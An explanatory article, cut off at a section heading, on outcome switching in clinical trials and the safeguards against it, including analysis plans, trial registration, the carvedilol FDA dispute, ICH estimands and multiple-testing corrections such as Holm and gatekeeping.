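# Analysis plans, trial registration and registered reports as safeguards against outcome switching

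## What outcome switching is and why it produces false findings

Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from those a study's researchers specified in advance, or changing which outcome counts as the main one, without disclosing it. An outcome is a quantity measured to judge an effect, such as the change in patients' scores on a depression questionnaire after eight weeks in an antidepressant trial. Drug regulators call it an endpoint. Most studies measure several outcomes, with the main conclusion based on the primary outcome and supported by the secondary ones.

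*The COMPare Trials Project*, an audit of trial reports in leading medical journals by Goldacre, Drysdale and Powell-Smith, does not count a changed outcome as a switch if the report discusses or explains the change.

Since the 1990s, medicine, psychology and economics have developed several safeguards against outcome switching. All of them are forms of pre-commitment, which means fixing outcomes or analyses on record before anyone can see the results. People who test AI models have recently taken an interest in them too. Researchers who switch outcomes have usually measured the reported outcome properly and done the calculations correctly. The safeguards are still needed because a statistical test's error rate holds only if the researchers chose the outcome without looking at the results.

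### Testing one outcome

Suppose a doctor matches patients in six pairs, gives one patient in each pair a new treatment and the other the old one, and finds that the new treatment does better in all six pairs. The new treatment may be better, or the result may be luck. To judge which, statisticians assume that the treatments do not differ (the null hypothesis) and calculate how often luck alone would produce a result at least this lopsided. If each treatment has an even chance of doing better in each pair, the new one does better in all six with probability (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. The old one is equally likely to do better in all six, and most tests are "two-sided", meaning they count extreme results in either direction, so the total is 2 in 64, or about 0.03. This is the p-value. People often misread it as the probability that the treatments are equally good, but it cannot be that, because the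 calculation assumes they are.

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant, and reject the null hypothesis, when p falls below 0.05. No mathematical result makes 0.05 the correct threshold. Wasserstein and Lazar's *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's 2016 guidance, opens with the statistician George Cobb's complaint that colleges teach 0.05 because journals use it, and people keep using it because they learned it in college.

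A false positive (Type I error) is a finding of an effect that doesn't exist, and a false negative (Type II error) is a failure to find a real one. With a significance threshold of 0.05, about 1 in 20 tests of useless treatments will produce a false positive. The share of significant findings that are wrong can be much higher. If researchers test 100 treatments of which 10 work, and they detect 8 of the 10, they will also get four or five false positives from the other 90. More than a third of their significant findings will then be wrong, even though they did nothing improper.

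Power is the probability that a study finds an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and it depends heavily on the number of participants. In a typical case from *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons in the analysis and sample size* (Vickerstaff, Omar and Ambler, 2019), a trial with 260 participants, half of them on the treatment, has 80% power to detect a medium-sized difference of 0.35 standard deviations. If the real difference is that size, one such trial in five would miss it. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022), the US drug regulator's advice to companies, ties the choice of sample size above all to the primary endpoint. A team can therefore spend years on a trial, fail to show an effect on the primary outcome, and still have a dozen secondary outcomes, one of which looks favourable.

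### Testing several and reporting one

If a trial tests a drug with no effect on five independent outcomes, each at the 5% significance level, each test has a 0.95 probability of correctly finding no effect. The probability that all five find no effect is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. The probability of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is therefore 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With 20 outcomes, it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

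| Independent outcomes, no true effect | Chance of at least one p below 0.05 | Chance of at least one p below 0.05 in the drug's favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |

The right-hand column matters because the FDA gives 22% for ten endpoints, while many textbooks give 40%. Both are correct, because a two-sided test splits its 5% evenly between false benefit and false harm, and the FDA counts only false benefits while the textbooks count both. The smaller figures are fairer for company trials, since no sponsor will promote an outcome on which its drug looks harmful. The larger figures are more accurate in fields where a theory can explain an effect in either direction.

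Real outcomes are rarely independent. A patient whose mood improves will probably sleep better as well, so the tests on mood and sleep tend to err together. *Using multiple outcomes in intervention studies* (Bishop, 2023) applies a formula from genetics that converts correlated outcomes into an effective number of independent ones. By that formula, five outcomes correlated at 0.4 count as about 4.4, and five correlated at 0.8 count as about 2.4. The 23% chance of a false positive then drops to roughly 20% and 12%, so moderate correlation helps very little. A larger sample does not help. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) simulated researchers who test up to ten outcomes of a useless treatment in search of a significant one. With ten uncorrelated outcomes, they found one roughly 40% of the time, and groups of 300 offered no more protection than groups of 30.

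Testing several outcomes does limited harm if the article reports every test. Suppose the five p-values are 0.61, 0.34, 0.03, 0.72 and 0.18. A reader who sees them all can discount the 0.03, and statisticians have standard corrections that divide the permitted error among the tests. If the article instead presents the third outcome as the primary one and omits the rest, the reader sees a single test with p = 0.03 and takes the risk of a false positive to be 1 in 20. The reported numbers are correct, but the reader cannot tell from the article that the researchers had four other chances to find a significant result. Among 1,000 trials of useless drugs, about 50 would reach significance if the researchers reported the one outcome they had planned, and about 226 would if they reported the best of five.

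### Four problems that look alike

Outcome switching is closely related to three other practices, and people often use the four names loosely. An imaginary trial shows the differences. The researchers plan to judge an antidepressant by a questionnaire score at eight weeks, and the drug fails on that measure.

- **Publication bias:** they put the whole trial in a drawer, or a journal turns it down because it found nothing.
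- **Outcome switching:** they publish, but with sleep quality, which happened to improve, in the place of the questionnaire score.
- **p-hacking:** they keep the questionnaire score and rework the analysis, dropping a few extreme patients or adjusting for age, until p falls below 0.05.
- **HARKing:** they notice that women under 40 improved and write an introduction that predicts exactly this. Norbert Kerr coined the word, short for hypothesizing after the results are known, in *HARKing* (1998).

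Researchers can measure publication bias and selective outcome reporting separately in at least one field. Companies must tell the FDA about every trial they intend to use for a drug's approval, so the agency's files include failures as well as successes. In *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) checked how journals had reported 105 antidepressant trials from those files. The FDA had judged 53 of the trials positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the 53 positive trials but only 25 of the others, so publication bias alone raised the ratio from about one to one to about two to one. Ten of those 25 were reported as positive because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped primary and secondary ones. This left 62 trials that appeared positive and 15 that did not, a ratio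 of about four to one. Reporting bias may be worse for antidepressants than for some other drugs. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner and colleagues note that studies of schizophrenia and anxiety drugs also found reporting bias, but less of it.

Outcome switching overlaps with p-hacking and HARKing. Stefan and Schönbrodt point out that trying several outcomes in turn looks like p-hacking when the outcomes all measure much the same thing, and like HARKing when the hypothesis has to change to fit the new outcome. Outcome switching also often involves failing to report a planned hypothesis that the data did not support, which Mark Rubin lists as one of three forms of HARKing in *When Does HARKing Hurt*.

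Not everyone agrees that HARKing is harmful. Rubin compared it to a Texan who fires at a barn wall and then paints targets around the holes, but his *The Costs of HARKing* argues that the twelve costs Kerr suggested are misconceived, lack evidence, belong to other practices, or overlook the protection that peer review and open data provide. He may be right, but his argument concerns where a hypothesis came from. It does not make a p-value valid if researchers picked it out of five without mentioning the other four.

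### Honest researchers do it too

Some of this may be cheating, but researchers also contribute to publication bias simply by not submitting dull results, as *Reducing bias and improving transparency in medical research* observes. In a survey by John and colleagues that Stefan and Schönbrodt cite, more than 60% of respondents admitted to reporting only some of their outcome measures. This was the most commonly admitted of the questionable practices in the survey, and respondents also rated it the most defensible.

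*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains how researchers acting in good faith can produce too many false positives. Let y be the data and φ the choices an analysis involves, such as which people to exclude, which groups to compare and which outcome to feature. If a researcher fixes φ beforehand and computes the test statistic T(y; φ), the p-value is valid. A researcher who runs many analyses and reports the best is fishing. Gelman and Loken write the case between these two as T(y; φ(y)). The researcher runs only one analysis, but the data shaped the choices, and different data would have led to a different, equally reasonable analysis. This raises the false-positive rate even without fishing.

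Gelman and Loken's most telling example is a pair of studies published in the same psychology journal in the same year. Beall and Tracy reported that women overall wear red or pink more often at peak fertility, which they defined as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle and compared with all other days. Durante and colleagues reported that fertility changes women's politics, with opposite effects in single and married women. They compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and excluded the rest. Each set of choices is easy to defend. Gelman and Loken accept that Beall and Tracy set out to test a single idea, but argue that if the data had come out differently, the team could have used the other study's days and truthfully said it was following the literature.

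Beall and Tracy could reply that this faults them for something they never did. Gelman and Loken concede that it may seem unfair, but they answer that a p-value is a statement about data that did not occur, so anyone who relies on one has to care what the analysis would have been if the data had been different. That seems right, and it means that readers need to know more than which analyses a team ran. The American Statistical Association's statement says that readers cannot draw valid conclusions from p-values without knowing "how many and which analyses were conducted". Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but said that this was still not enough. A complete list of those analyses leaves out the ones the team would have run on different data, and only a plan written before the data came in can establish what they were.

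They add that this multiplicity would not matter much where true effects are large and measurements precise, but that it does harm in small, noisy studies of slight effects.

### The safeguards side by side

Four kinds of plan are in general use. A statistical analysis plan (SAP) sets out in detail how a trial's analysts will treat the data. Trial registration is a public, dated entry of a trial's design and outcomes in a registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov. Preregistration, the form most common in psychology, is a dated record of hypotheses and analyses; economists call the detailed version a pre-analysis plan. A registered report is a journal article for which, before the results exist, reviewers judge the methods and the journal promises publication.

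| Safeguard | Who writes it | Deadline | Who can see it | Who checks it | Problems it can touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical analysis plan | The trial's statisticians | Before unblinding, the moment when analysts learn which participants received which treatment | Sponsor and regulator; the public sometimes, usually later | The regulator's statisticians | Outcome switching, p-hacking, HARKing |
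| Trial registration | The sponsor or lead investigator | Before the first participant enrols | Anyone | Registry staff, for completeness; editors and outside auditors, if they choose | Publication bias, outcome switching; HARKing in part |
| Preregistration | The researchers | Before they see the data | Anyone, sometimes after a delay | Usually nobody in advance; reviewers and readers, if they choose | Outcome switching, p-hacking, HARKing; publication bias in part |
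| Registered report | The researchers, with changes that reviewers ask for | Before the results exist | Editors and reviewers first, then anyone | Reviewers, before the study and again after it | All four |

The last column overstates the protection, because a plan can help only if somebody compares it with the article. Journal readers can't do that when the SAP stays in a company's files. A registry entry names the outcomes but often includes little about the analysis, which leaves plenty of room for p-hacking. Registration also reveals unpublished trials but doesn't get them published, whereas a journal that accepts a registered report commits to publishing it before knowing whether the result is interesting. De Vries and colleagues suggest that this commitment also reduces the pressure on authors to oversell their findings.

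The timing of a change matters as much as whether readers can see it. The FDA advises companies not to change the analysis plan after they have unblinded the treatment assignments and run the analyses. By then, nobody can tell whether a change improves the analysis or just makes the result look better.

### Confirming and exploring

It is still acceptable to look at data without a plan. In confirmatory research, researchers state a hypothesis and a test before seeing whether the data support it, while in exploratory research they search the data for hypotheses worth testing. Drug regulation allows both. The FDA classifies endpoints as primary, secondary or exploratory, and it asks for no multiple-testing correction on the exploratory ones because companies generally do not draw conclusions from them. Gelman and Loken consider it completely reasonable for good scientists to refine their hypotheses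 in the light of the data, and say they have often done so themselves.

They also imagine a researcher who cheerfully agrees that the paper would have been different with other data, and replies that it should have been, since a paper ought to report what its authors found. They are sympathetic to this, but a researcher who takes this position has to give up the p-value, because the 5% no longer describes the risk of a false positive. The result is then only a lead, and turning it into a finding takes new data. If the promising outcome is named as the primary one before a second trial starts, that trial runs the ordinary 1 in 20 risk of a false positive, however many outcomes were tried in the first. Readers will know to ask for a second trial only if the first was reported as exploratory.

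## 1996 to 1998: drug regulators require the analysis plan before unblinding

In the spring of 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide whether a result that nobody had planned to test for could support a new use for carvedilol, a drug that slows the heart and relaxes the blood vessels. The FDA had already approved carvedilol for high blood pressure, and its maker, SmithKline Beecham, now wanted to sell it for heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs.

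The company had run four American trials with 1,094 patients, 696 on carvedilol and 398 on a placebo. Three had exercise tolerance as their primary outcome, and none of them showed a statistically significant effect on it, according to Sensible Medicine's *Can Data Just Speak for Itself?*, a doctor's later account of the dispute. But 31 placebo patients (7.8%) had died, compared with 22 carvedilol patients (3.2%), a difference with a p-value below 0.001. The researchers had not listed total deaths as a primary or secondary outcome.

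Even "exercise tolerance" could be measured in more than one way. PRECISE, one of the three trials, used both a walking test and a treadmill test. The American College of Cardiology (2010) reports a p-value of 0.048 for the walking test and no significant difference for the treadmill test, so whether the trial succeeded depended on which test counted.

The fourth trial did meet its primary outcome, clinical progression, which meant death from heart failure, a hospital stay for it, or a lasting increase in medication. An abstract on Stanford Health Care's website gives the rates as 21% on placebo and 11% on carvedilol (p = 0.008).

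On 2 May 1996 the FDA's advisory committee of outside experts voted 4–2 against recommending carvedilol for heart failure. Press reports gave different reasons. *SmithKline drug setback* (Grimond, 1996) reported that the committee thought six months too short to establish a benefit, while *SB Fails To Get CHF Backing For Carvedilol* (The Pharma Letter, 1996) cited the lack of a second trial confirming the successful one. Sensible Medicine puts most weight on the missed primary outcomes.

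### Should the deaths have counted?

The argument reached the letters page of the *New England Journal of Medicine* that October, in an exchange by Moyé, Abernethy and colleagues (1996). In 1999 the biostatisticians Lloyd Fisher and Lemuel Moyé wrote a joint introduction to the case, *Carvedilol and the Food and Drug Administration approval process* (Fisher and Moyé, 1999), which sets out the trials and the FDA's usual standard for approval. Fisher then defended counting the deaths, and Moyé argued against it.

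There are good arguments for Fisher's side. A primary outcome is often a compromise, because a company that runs six-month trials with a few hundred patients each can't expect enough deaths to show a difference and has to plan around something that changes in more patients. Survival still matters more than walking, and death takes the least judgement to measure. In one of the three exercise trials, 15.5% of the placebo patients died, against 1.1% of those on the highest dose, according to the abstract hosted by Stanford Health Care. The p-value was also very small. The crudest correction for trying several outcomes is to multiply the p-value by the number tried, and a p-value of 0.001 would still be no higher than 0.05 after correcting for 50 outcomes.

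Moyé's reply, as Sensible Medicine retells it, was that a trial starts with a fixed allowance for false positives, and researchers who assign all of it to the primary outcome have none left when that outcome fails. This argument is open to the objection that it treats an accounting rule as a fact about the drug. A better defence of the rule is that multiplying the p-value by 50 assumes someone can count the possible outcomes, and here nobody could. If deaths had been level and hospital admissions, heart attacks or deaths among the sickest patients had halved, the company would presumably have brought that result to the FDA instead. Gelman and Loken describe this problem, in which the choice of analysis depends on the data, and no correction can fix it afterwards.

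The mortality result also rested on only 53 deaths, and the company had ended the trials early so that placebo patients could have the drug. Stopping a trial when a difference looks large tends to overstate the effect, because chance may have inflated the difference at that point and no further data will come in to correct it.

Similar unexpected findings for other heart drugs did not hold up. Sensible Medicine gives the examples of vesnarinone and amlodipine, which both showed large reductions in deaths in a first trial where deaths were not the primary outcome. Larger trials confirmed neither result. Moyé (2001), in *Random research*, paired carvedilol with losartan, which had seemed to reduce deaths in a trial designed to measure kidney function but did not in a larger one. Of these four drugs, only carvedilol had its result confirmed, but people chose these examples to make a point, so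 one in four is a poor guide to how often such findings hold up.

Sensible Medicine goes too far in concluding that the mortality finding was therefore "highly likely to be a false positive". When a trial misses its primary outcome, nobody can state the error rate of the findings that come after it, but that isn't evidence that the drug doesn't work. One reader of the article rejected adjustment altogether, arguing that if the police clear one suspect and arrest another, the second suspect's fingerprints count for as much as they ever did. That is right if the police had some reason to suspect the second person, but not if they found the match by running a smudged print through a database of millions. Another reader imagined the same death rates in a trial of two placebos, one blue and one red, and asked whether doctors should start prescribing the red one. Nobody would, which suggests that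 people who found the carvedilol deaths convincing were also relying on what they already believed about the drug.

In February 1997 the committee reconsidered and voted 8–2 in favour, as BioCentury's *Cardiovascular panel relents* (1997) reported. It had a new trial from Australia and New Zealand, which followed 415 patients for at least 15 months. According to *More News on Carvedilol*, that trial also found no improvement in exercise, but those results and a reanalysis of the American data presumably swayed the panel. Sensible Medicine adds that the second committee had more clinicians.

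The FDA then approved carvedilol for heart failure, but with a narrower claim than SmithKline Beecham had wanted. The company had asked to say that the drug reduced "morbidity and mortality". According to The Pharma Letter's *FDA clears SB's carvedilol for CHF*, the FDA approved it for reducing the progression of the disease, which is close to the primary outcome of the one American trial that had succeeded.

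Later trials showed that carvedilol and two other beta blockers save lives in heart failure. That doesn't settle the argument, because regulators have to judge a rule by every drug it would let through, and this one would also have let through vesnarinone. People also forget which outcome was primary. The American College of Cardiology's *The Effects of Carvedilol on Morbidity and Mortality* (2010) lists total mortality as a primary endpoint of the American programme and exercise as a secondary one. That may describe the pooled analysis, but a doctor reading it would not guess that there had been a dispute.

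### What the 1998 guideline settled

The FDA had slowly concluded that companies must write down their analysis in advance. According to FDA slides on the history of its evidence standards, in 1962, and until the 1970s or 1980s, the agency "had only a poor idea of what a well-controlled study was". The slides list fully specified protocols and statistical plans among the things it learned.

Regulators and drug companies agree on common standards through the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). In February 1998 it adopted E9, *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, a guideline already in preparation during the carvedilol dispute. E9 is guidance, not law, so a company may use another method if it can persuade the regulator that the method is sound.

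E9 divides the plan between two documents. The protocol, which the company writes before the trial begins, has to give the primary outcome and the reason for choosing it. It also has to describe the main features of the analysis and how the analysts will handle foreseeable problems. The SAP adds technical detail, including procedures for the secondary outcomes. The company can finish the SAP after the last patient's last visit, as long as it does so before unblinding. E9 also calls for a formal record of when the company finalised the SAP and when it broke the blind, because the SAP's value depends on the order of those dates.

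The late deadline allows what E9 calls the blind review. Between the last measurement and the unblinding, the statisticians go through the data with the treatment labels hidden. They might find that 30 patients missed the final visit, that one blood pressure reading is impossible, or that the scores are too lopsided for the planned test to work well. They can then decide whom to exclude, define what counts as an outlier, transform the scores or switch to a different test. They can't deliberately favour the drug with these choices, because they don't know who took it. Anyone who has seen unblinded results, for example in an interim analysis, should take no part.

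Reviewers can sometimes infer treatment assignments from blinded data, though. Beta blockers slow the pulse, so someone reviewing a carvedilol trial could guess many of the assignments from the heart rates. Blinding is a better safeguard when reviewers settle the plan before looking at such measurements.

E9 pays particular attention to which patients to analyse. It distinguishes two groups:

- **The full analysis set** comes as close as possible to everyone the researchers randomised, each in the group to which chance assigned them. E9 accepts only a few reasons for leaving someone out, such as never having taken a dose.
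- **The per-protocol set** contains the patients who followed the protocol well enough, for instance by taking most of their pills and having no major violations. The company has to define the reasons for exclusion before unblinding.

Randomisation makes the groups alike apart from the treatment, and removing patients because of what they did afterwards can undo that. If the drug makes the frailest patients feel sick and they stop taking it, a per-protocol analysis compares the sturdier patients on the drug with both frail and sturdy patients on placebo. E9 therefore treats the full analysis set as the main one when a company wants to show that its drug is better. It suggests analysing both sets, because agreement between them makes the result more credible. The full set is less safe when the aim is to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, because patients who stop their treatment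 make the two groups look more alike.

Under E9, if the blind review leads a company to change a main feature of the analysis, it has to amend the protocol, but it can make smaller changes by updating the SAP. After unblinding, redefining the primary outcome is almost always unacceptable. Only analyses that the protocol or its amendments provide for can count as confirmatory, and the final report has to separate decisions the statisticians made blind from those they made afterwards. The audits described later examine whether companies and academics follow these rules.

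Regulators have kept some room for judgement. A later trial, CAPRICORN, tested carvedilol in 1,959 patients who had recently had a heart attack. Deaths fell from 15% to 12% (p = 0.03), but the plan had required a p-value of 0.004 for that outcome. The FDA approved the new use in 2003 anyway, after its committee had considered the drug's other trials and the record of other beta blockers. Everyone involved knew that the result had missed its threshold and by how much, which they could not have known in 1996. Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *GSK Coreg adds mortality claim* points out that the label didn't mention the missed threshold, so patients and doctors didn't necessarily know about it.

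### What a plan settles for one outcome

The primary outcome of the imaginary antidepressant trial, a questionnaire score at eight weeks, leaves at least seven things undecided. The middle column shows what a good SAP might contain.

| Choice | A precise plan | What a vague plan still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Change in total score since the visit before treatment began | Percentage change; share of patients whose score halves; mood questions only |
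| Time point | Week 8, counting visits from day 50 to day 62 | Week 6; the average of weeks 4 to 8; the last visit, whenever it was |
| Population | Everyone randomised who took at least one dose | Patients who finished; patients who took 80% of their pills |
| Missing data | Estimate missing scores from similar patients' scores, by a stated method | Carry the last score forward; drop the patient |
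| Model | A named regression using the scores from every visit | A plain comparison of averages at week 8 |
| Covariates (other factors the model adjusts for) | Starting score and hospital | Add age, sex or number of past episodes |
| Test | Two-sided, at the 5% level | One-sided; a test based on ranks |

With two defensible options in each row, there are 2⁷, or 128, ways to carry out "the planned analysis". Most would give similar answers, so the risk of a false positive is far lower than with 128 separate tests. But a drug's p-value will often be 0.07 under one version and below 0.05 under another, and an article reporting the second result would still truthfully name the outcome in the protocol.

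The order of the rows also matters, because analysts can't choose a method for handling missing scores until they have decided whose scores they need. Covariates should be measured before treatment begins, because adjusting for something the drug may have changed, such as how well patients slept in week 4, can remove part of the effect the trial was designed to measure.

### Two answers from the same trial

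An analysis plan can be complete and still leave it unclear what "the effect" means. *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are* (Cro, Kahan and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that compared weekly with daily insulin in people with type 2 diabetes. The outcome was the change in glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. Weekly insulin would have lowered it by an estimated 0.18 percentage points more than daily insulin (p = 0.08) if all patients had kept to their assigned insulin and taken no additional treatment. When patients were counted regardless of what they took, the difference was 0.09 points (p = 0.35). Neither difference is statistically significant, but the first is twice the second, and both are correct because they answer different questions.

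The first number estimates what the drug does to people who take it as directed, and the second what happens when doctors prescribe it to real patients. The ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1), requires companies to decide which they are asking before they design the trial. An estimand is an exact statement of the effect a study is meant to estimate, and it has five attributes:

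- **Treatments:** weekly insulin against daily insulin.
- **Population:** people with type 2 diabetes who meet the entry criteria.
- **Variable:** each patient's change in glycated haemoglobin.
- **Intercurrent events:** what to do about patients who stop their insulin or add another treatment.
- **Summary:** the difference between the two groups' averages.

The two insulin results differ because of the fourth attribute, the handling of intercurrent events. An intercurrent event is anything that happens after treatment starts, such as stopping the drug or dying, that changes what the measurement means or prevents it from existing. Missing data are a separate problem. A patient who stops the pills but comes to the final visit has had an intercurrent event but has no missing score. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2017), a draft of the addendum, listed only four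 attributes, and the final version added the treatments.

ICH describes five strategies for handling intercurrent events, and they can give very different results. Suppose the antidepressant trial has 100 patients in each group. Everyone on placebo finishes and improves by 10 points. On the drug, 80 patients finish and improve by 12 points. The other 20 stop in week 2 because of side effects, having improved by 3 points. By week 8, when some of them are taking other medicines, they have improved by 7 points in total.

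| Strategy | What it asks | Drug's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | What happens to everyone given the drug, whether or not they keep taking it? | 1.0 point |
| Hypothetical | What if nobody had stopped? (assuming those 20 would have improved like the rest) | 2.0 points |
| Composite | What if stopping counts as a failure, with no improvement? | −0.4 points |
| While on treatment | How much do patients improve up to the point when they stop? | 0.2 points |
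| Principal stratum | What is the effect in people who can tolerate the drug? | Unknown without further assumptions |

The last row has no figure because nobody knows which placebo patients would have tolerated the drug. Comparing the 80 patients who finished with all 100 on placebo gives a difference of 2 points, but ICH warns against this comparison because the two groups may be different kinds of people. The hypothetical figure also needs a strong assumption, and ICH doubts that regulators should care how patients would have done if they had kept taking a drug that was making them ill.

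A team that leaves the strategy open can therefore choose any result from a small harm to a 2-point benefit without changing its outcome measure. ICH wants the question to come first and determine the method, and warns that changing the estimand during a trial can make the trial less credible. Any such change should normally go into a protocol amendment. The trial report should label each analysis as planned in advance, added while the trial was still blind, or done after unblinding.

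Journal readers can seldom tell which question a trial answered. Cro and colleagues examined 255 randomised trials that six leading medical journals published in 2020. No article stated all five attributes of its primary estimand. The reviewers, who were statisticians, could work them out from the methods in 117 articles (46%) and expected ordinary readers to do so less often. Intercurrent events occurred in 95% of the trials, and in about half of all trials the reviewers couldn't tell how the analysts had handled them.

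Some articles would mislead even a careful reader. In a trial of baricitinib for eczema, the analysis included every randomised patient, which normally means it addresses the treatment-policy question. But the analysts had discarded all scores from after a patient stopped the drug or needed rescue treatment, so the result estimated the drug's effect if neither had happened. Of 24 trials in which patients died and death was not itself the outcome, 19 estimated the effect as if nobody had died.

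The plans were not much clearer. Cro and colleagues found a public protocol or SAP for 231 of the trials, and only four of these fully defined the primary estimand. Many of the trials began before ICH finished the addendum, so the plans for later trials may be clearer.

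## 1998 to 2022: dividing one error rate among many endpoints

An analysis plan can specify exactly how a trial will judge one endpoint without saying how it will handle several. E9 recommends a single primary endpoint for most trials, but many diseases cause more than one kind of harm, and companies want to advertise benefits beyond the one that gets a drug approved. Regulators therefore had to explain how a company can test several endpoints while keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 1 in 20, the same as for a single endpoint.

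The family-wise error rate is the risk of at least one false positive among all the endpoints on which a company might base a claim. Statisticians limit it to a fixed level, written α (alpha) and usually set at 5%. In *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), the European drug regulator, then the EMEA and now the EMA, asked companies to control this rate "in the strong sense", meaning that the limit must hold whichever endpoints the drug really affects.

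A weaker kind of control holds only if the drug does nothing at all. For example, a company could run one overall test and, if that succeeded, test each endpoint at 5%. If the drug greatly reduces hospital admissions but has no effect on ten other independent endpoints, the overall test will almost always succeed, and the company then has a 40% chance of making at least one false claim about the other ten.

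### One trial, three p-values

Suppose a company compares a heart failure drug with a placebo and measures three endpoints. The drug does better on all of them, with p-values of 0.012 for hospital admissions, 0.030 for deaths and 0.060 for exercise. The number of claims the company can make depends on which method it chose. The FDA describes most of the common methods in an appendix to its guidance on multiple endpoints.

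The Bonferroni method divides α equally among the endpoints, so each p-value has to fall below 0.05/3, or about 0.0167. Only admissions passes, so the company can make one claim. The method works because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. With a 1.67% risk on each of three endpoints, the chance of at least one false positive is therefore at most 5%, however the endpoints are correlated. If the endpoints are independent, the true risk is 4.9%, so the method gives up almost no power. If they always move together, the true risk is only 1.7%, and the company loses power unnecessarily.

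The shares can be unequal. A company that cared most about deaths could assign 0.035 to deaths, 0.010 to admissions and 0.005 to exercise. It would still get one claim from these data, but the claim would be about deaths.

Holm's method starts in the same way and then relaxes the threshold after each success:

1. Put the p-values in order and compare the smallest with α/3.
2. If it passes, compare the next with α/2.
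3. If that passes too, compare the largest with α.
4. Stop at the first failure, and make no claim about that endpoint or any that remain.

Here 0.012 is below 0.0167, but 0.030 is above 0.025, so the company again has one claim. If the p-value for deaths had been 0.020, the company could have made a claim about deaths under Holm but not under Bonferroni. Holm never allows fewer claims than an equal Bonferroni split, and it needs no extra assumptions.

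Hochberg's method uses the same thresholds but starts from the largest p-value. As soon as one passes, the company can claim that endpoint and every endpoint with a smaller p-value. With the example's data it also allows one claim, but if the p-value for exercise had been 0.045, Hochberg would have allowed all three claims and Holm still only one. However, Hochberg's error rate can exceed the 5% limit when endpoints are negatively correlated, that is, when patients who do better on one tend to do worse on another.

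### Why Holm is safe: the closed testing principle

The closed testing principle explains why Holm's method can give back some of the error allowance after each success without raising the overall error rate above 5%. The statistician lists every combination of endpoints that the drug might fail to affect and tests each combination at the full 5%. The company can claim an effect on an endpoint only if the tests reject every combination that includes it.

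Three endpoints have seven combinations. The table tests each one with Bonferroni, dividing 5% by the number of endpoints in the combination.

| Hypothesis: the drug has no effect on... | Smallest p-value | Threshold | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, deaths and exercise | 0.012 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| Admissions and deaths | 0.012 | 0.025 | Yes |
| Admissions and exercise | 0.012 | 0.025 | Yes |
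| Deaths and exercise | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| Admissions | 0.012 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Deaths | 0.030 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Exercise | 0.060 | 0.05 | No |

All four rows that include admissions are rejected, so the company can claim fewer admissions. It can't claim fewer deaths, because the fourth row is not rejected. That row covers the possibility that the drug affects neither deaths nor exercise, in which case the smaller of the two p-values would be 0.030 or lower about 6% of the time by chance.

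Whatever the drug does, one row lists exactly the endpoints it doesn't affect. The company can make a false claim only if the test wrongly rejects that row, which happens at most 5% of the time. The 5% limit holds however many claims the company makes. Holm's method is a shortcut that gives the same answers as this table.

The statistician also has some choice in how to test each row. If the plan had reserved the whole 5% in the fourth row for deaths, 0.030 would have been low enough. With the methods that follow, the statistician makes such choices in advance.

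### Testing in a fixed order

In fixed-sequence testing, the company lists its endpoints in order before the trial and tests each at the full 5% level, stopping at the first failure. It doesn't need to divide α among them, because it can make a false claim only if it gets a false positive on the first listed endpoint that the drug doesn't affect, which happens at most 5% of the time.

The number of claims the company can make depends on the order of testing. If it starts with exercise, it must stop at 0.060 and can claim nothing, even though the p-value for admissions is 0.012. If the order is admissions, deaths, exercise, it can make two claims. Of the six possible orders, two allow two claims, two allow one and two allow none. The FDA gives a more extreme example in which the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and the second 0.001. The second result doesn't count as statistically significant,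 although it would have under the Bonferroni method.

A company that could choose the order after seeing the results would test the endpoints from the smallest p-value to the largest and claim every one below 0.05, as if it had made no correction. With three independent endpoints and an ineffective drug, its chance of at least one false claim would be about 14%. The EMEA therefore requires the protocol to state the order.

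It suggests ordering endpoints by seriousness or by when they occur, so a depression trial might test the acute effect first and the prevention of progression second. The FDA adds that companies often rank endpoints by how likely they are to succeed. These criteria can conflict, as they did in the three carvedilol trials that had exercise tolerance as their primary outcome.

### Gates between primary and secondary endpoints

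Gatekeeping applies the same idea to groups of endpoints. The company tests its secondary endpoints only if the results for the primary endpoints meet one of two conditions.

With a serial gate, every primary endpoint has to succeed before any secondary endpoint can be tested. Suppose admissions and deaths are both primary, with p-values below 0.05, and exercise is secondary. The company can then test exercise at the full 5% level. Exercise fails at p = 0.060, so the company can claim only the two primary endpoints. If exercise had been the only primary endpoint, the company could not have tested the other two and could have claimed nothing.

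With a parallel gate, one successful primary endpoint is enough to move on to the secondary endpoints, but the company has to divide α among the primary endpoints. Admissions passes at 0.025 and deaths fails, so the company can test exercise, but only with the 0.025 that admissions released, and it ends up with one claim. The FDA accepts that a company may prefer Bonferroni, although Holm is more powerful for the primary endpoints. Under Holm, the released allowance goes to the other primary endpoints first, so nothing is left for the secondary ones unless every primary endpoint succeeds.

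A gate doesn't make every secondary result a separate benefit. The EMEA gives the example of patients with schizophrenia whose depressive symptoms disappear as they go into remission. The company can't advertise the drug as an antidepressant on that basis, because the patients' mood improved as a direct result of their schizophrenia improving.

### Drawing the plan as a graph

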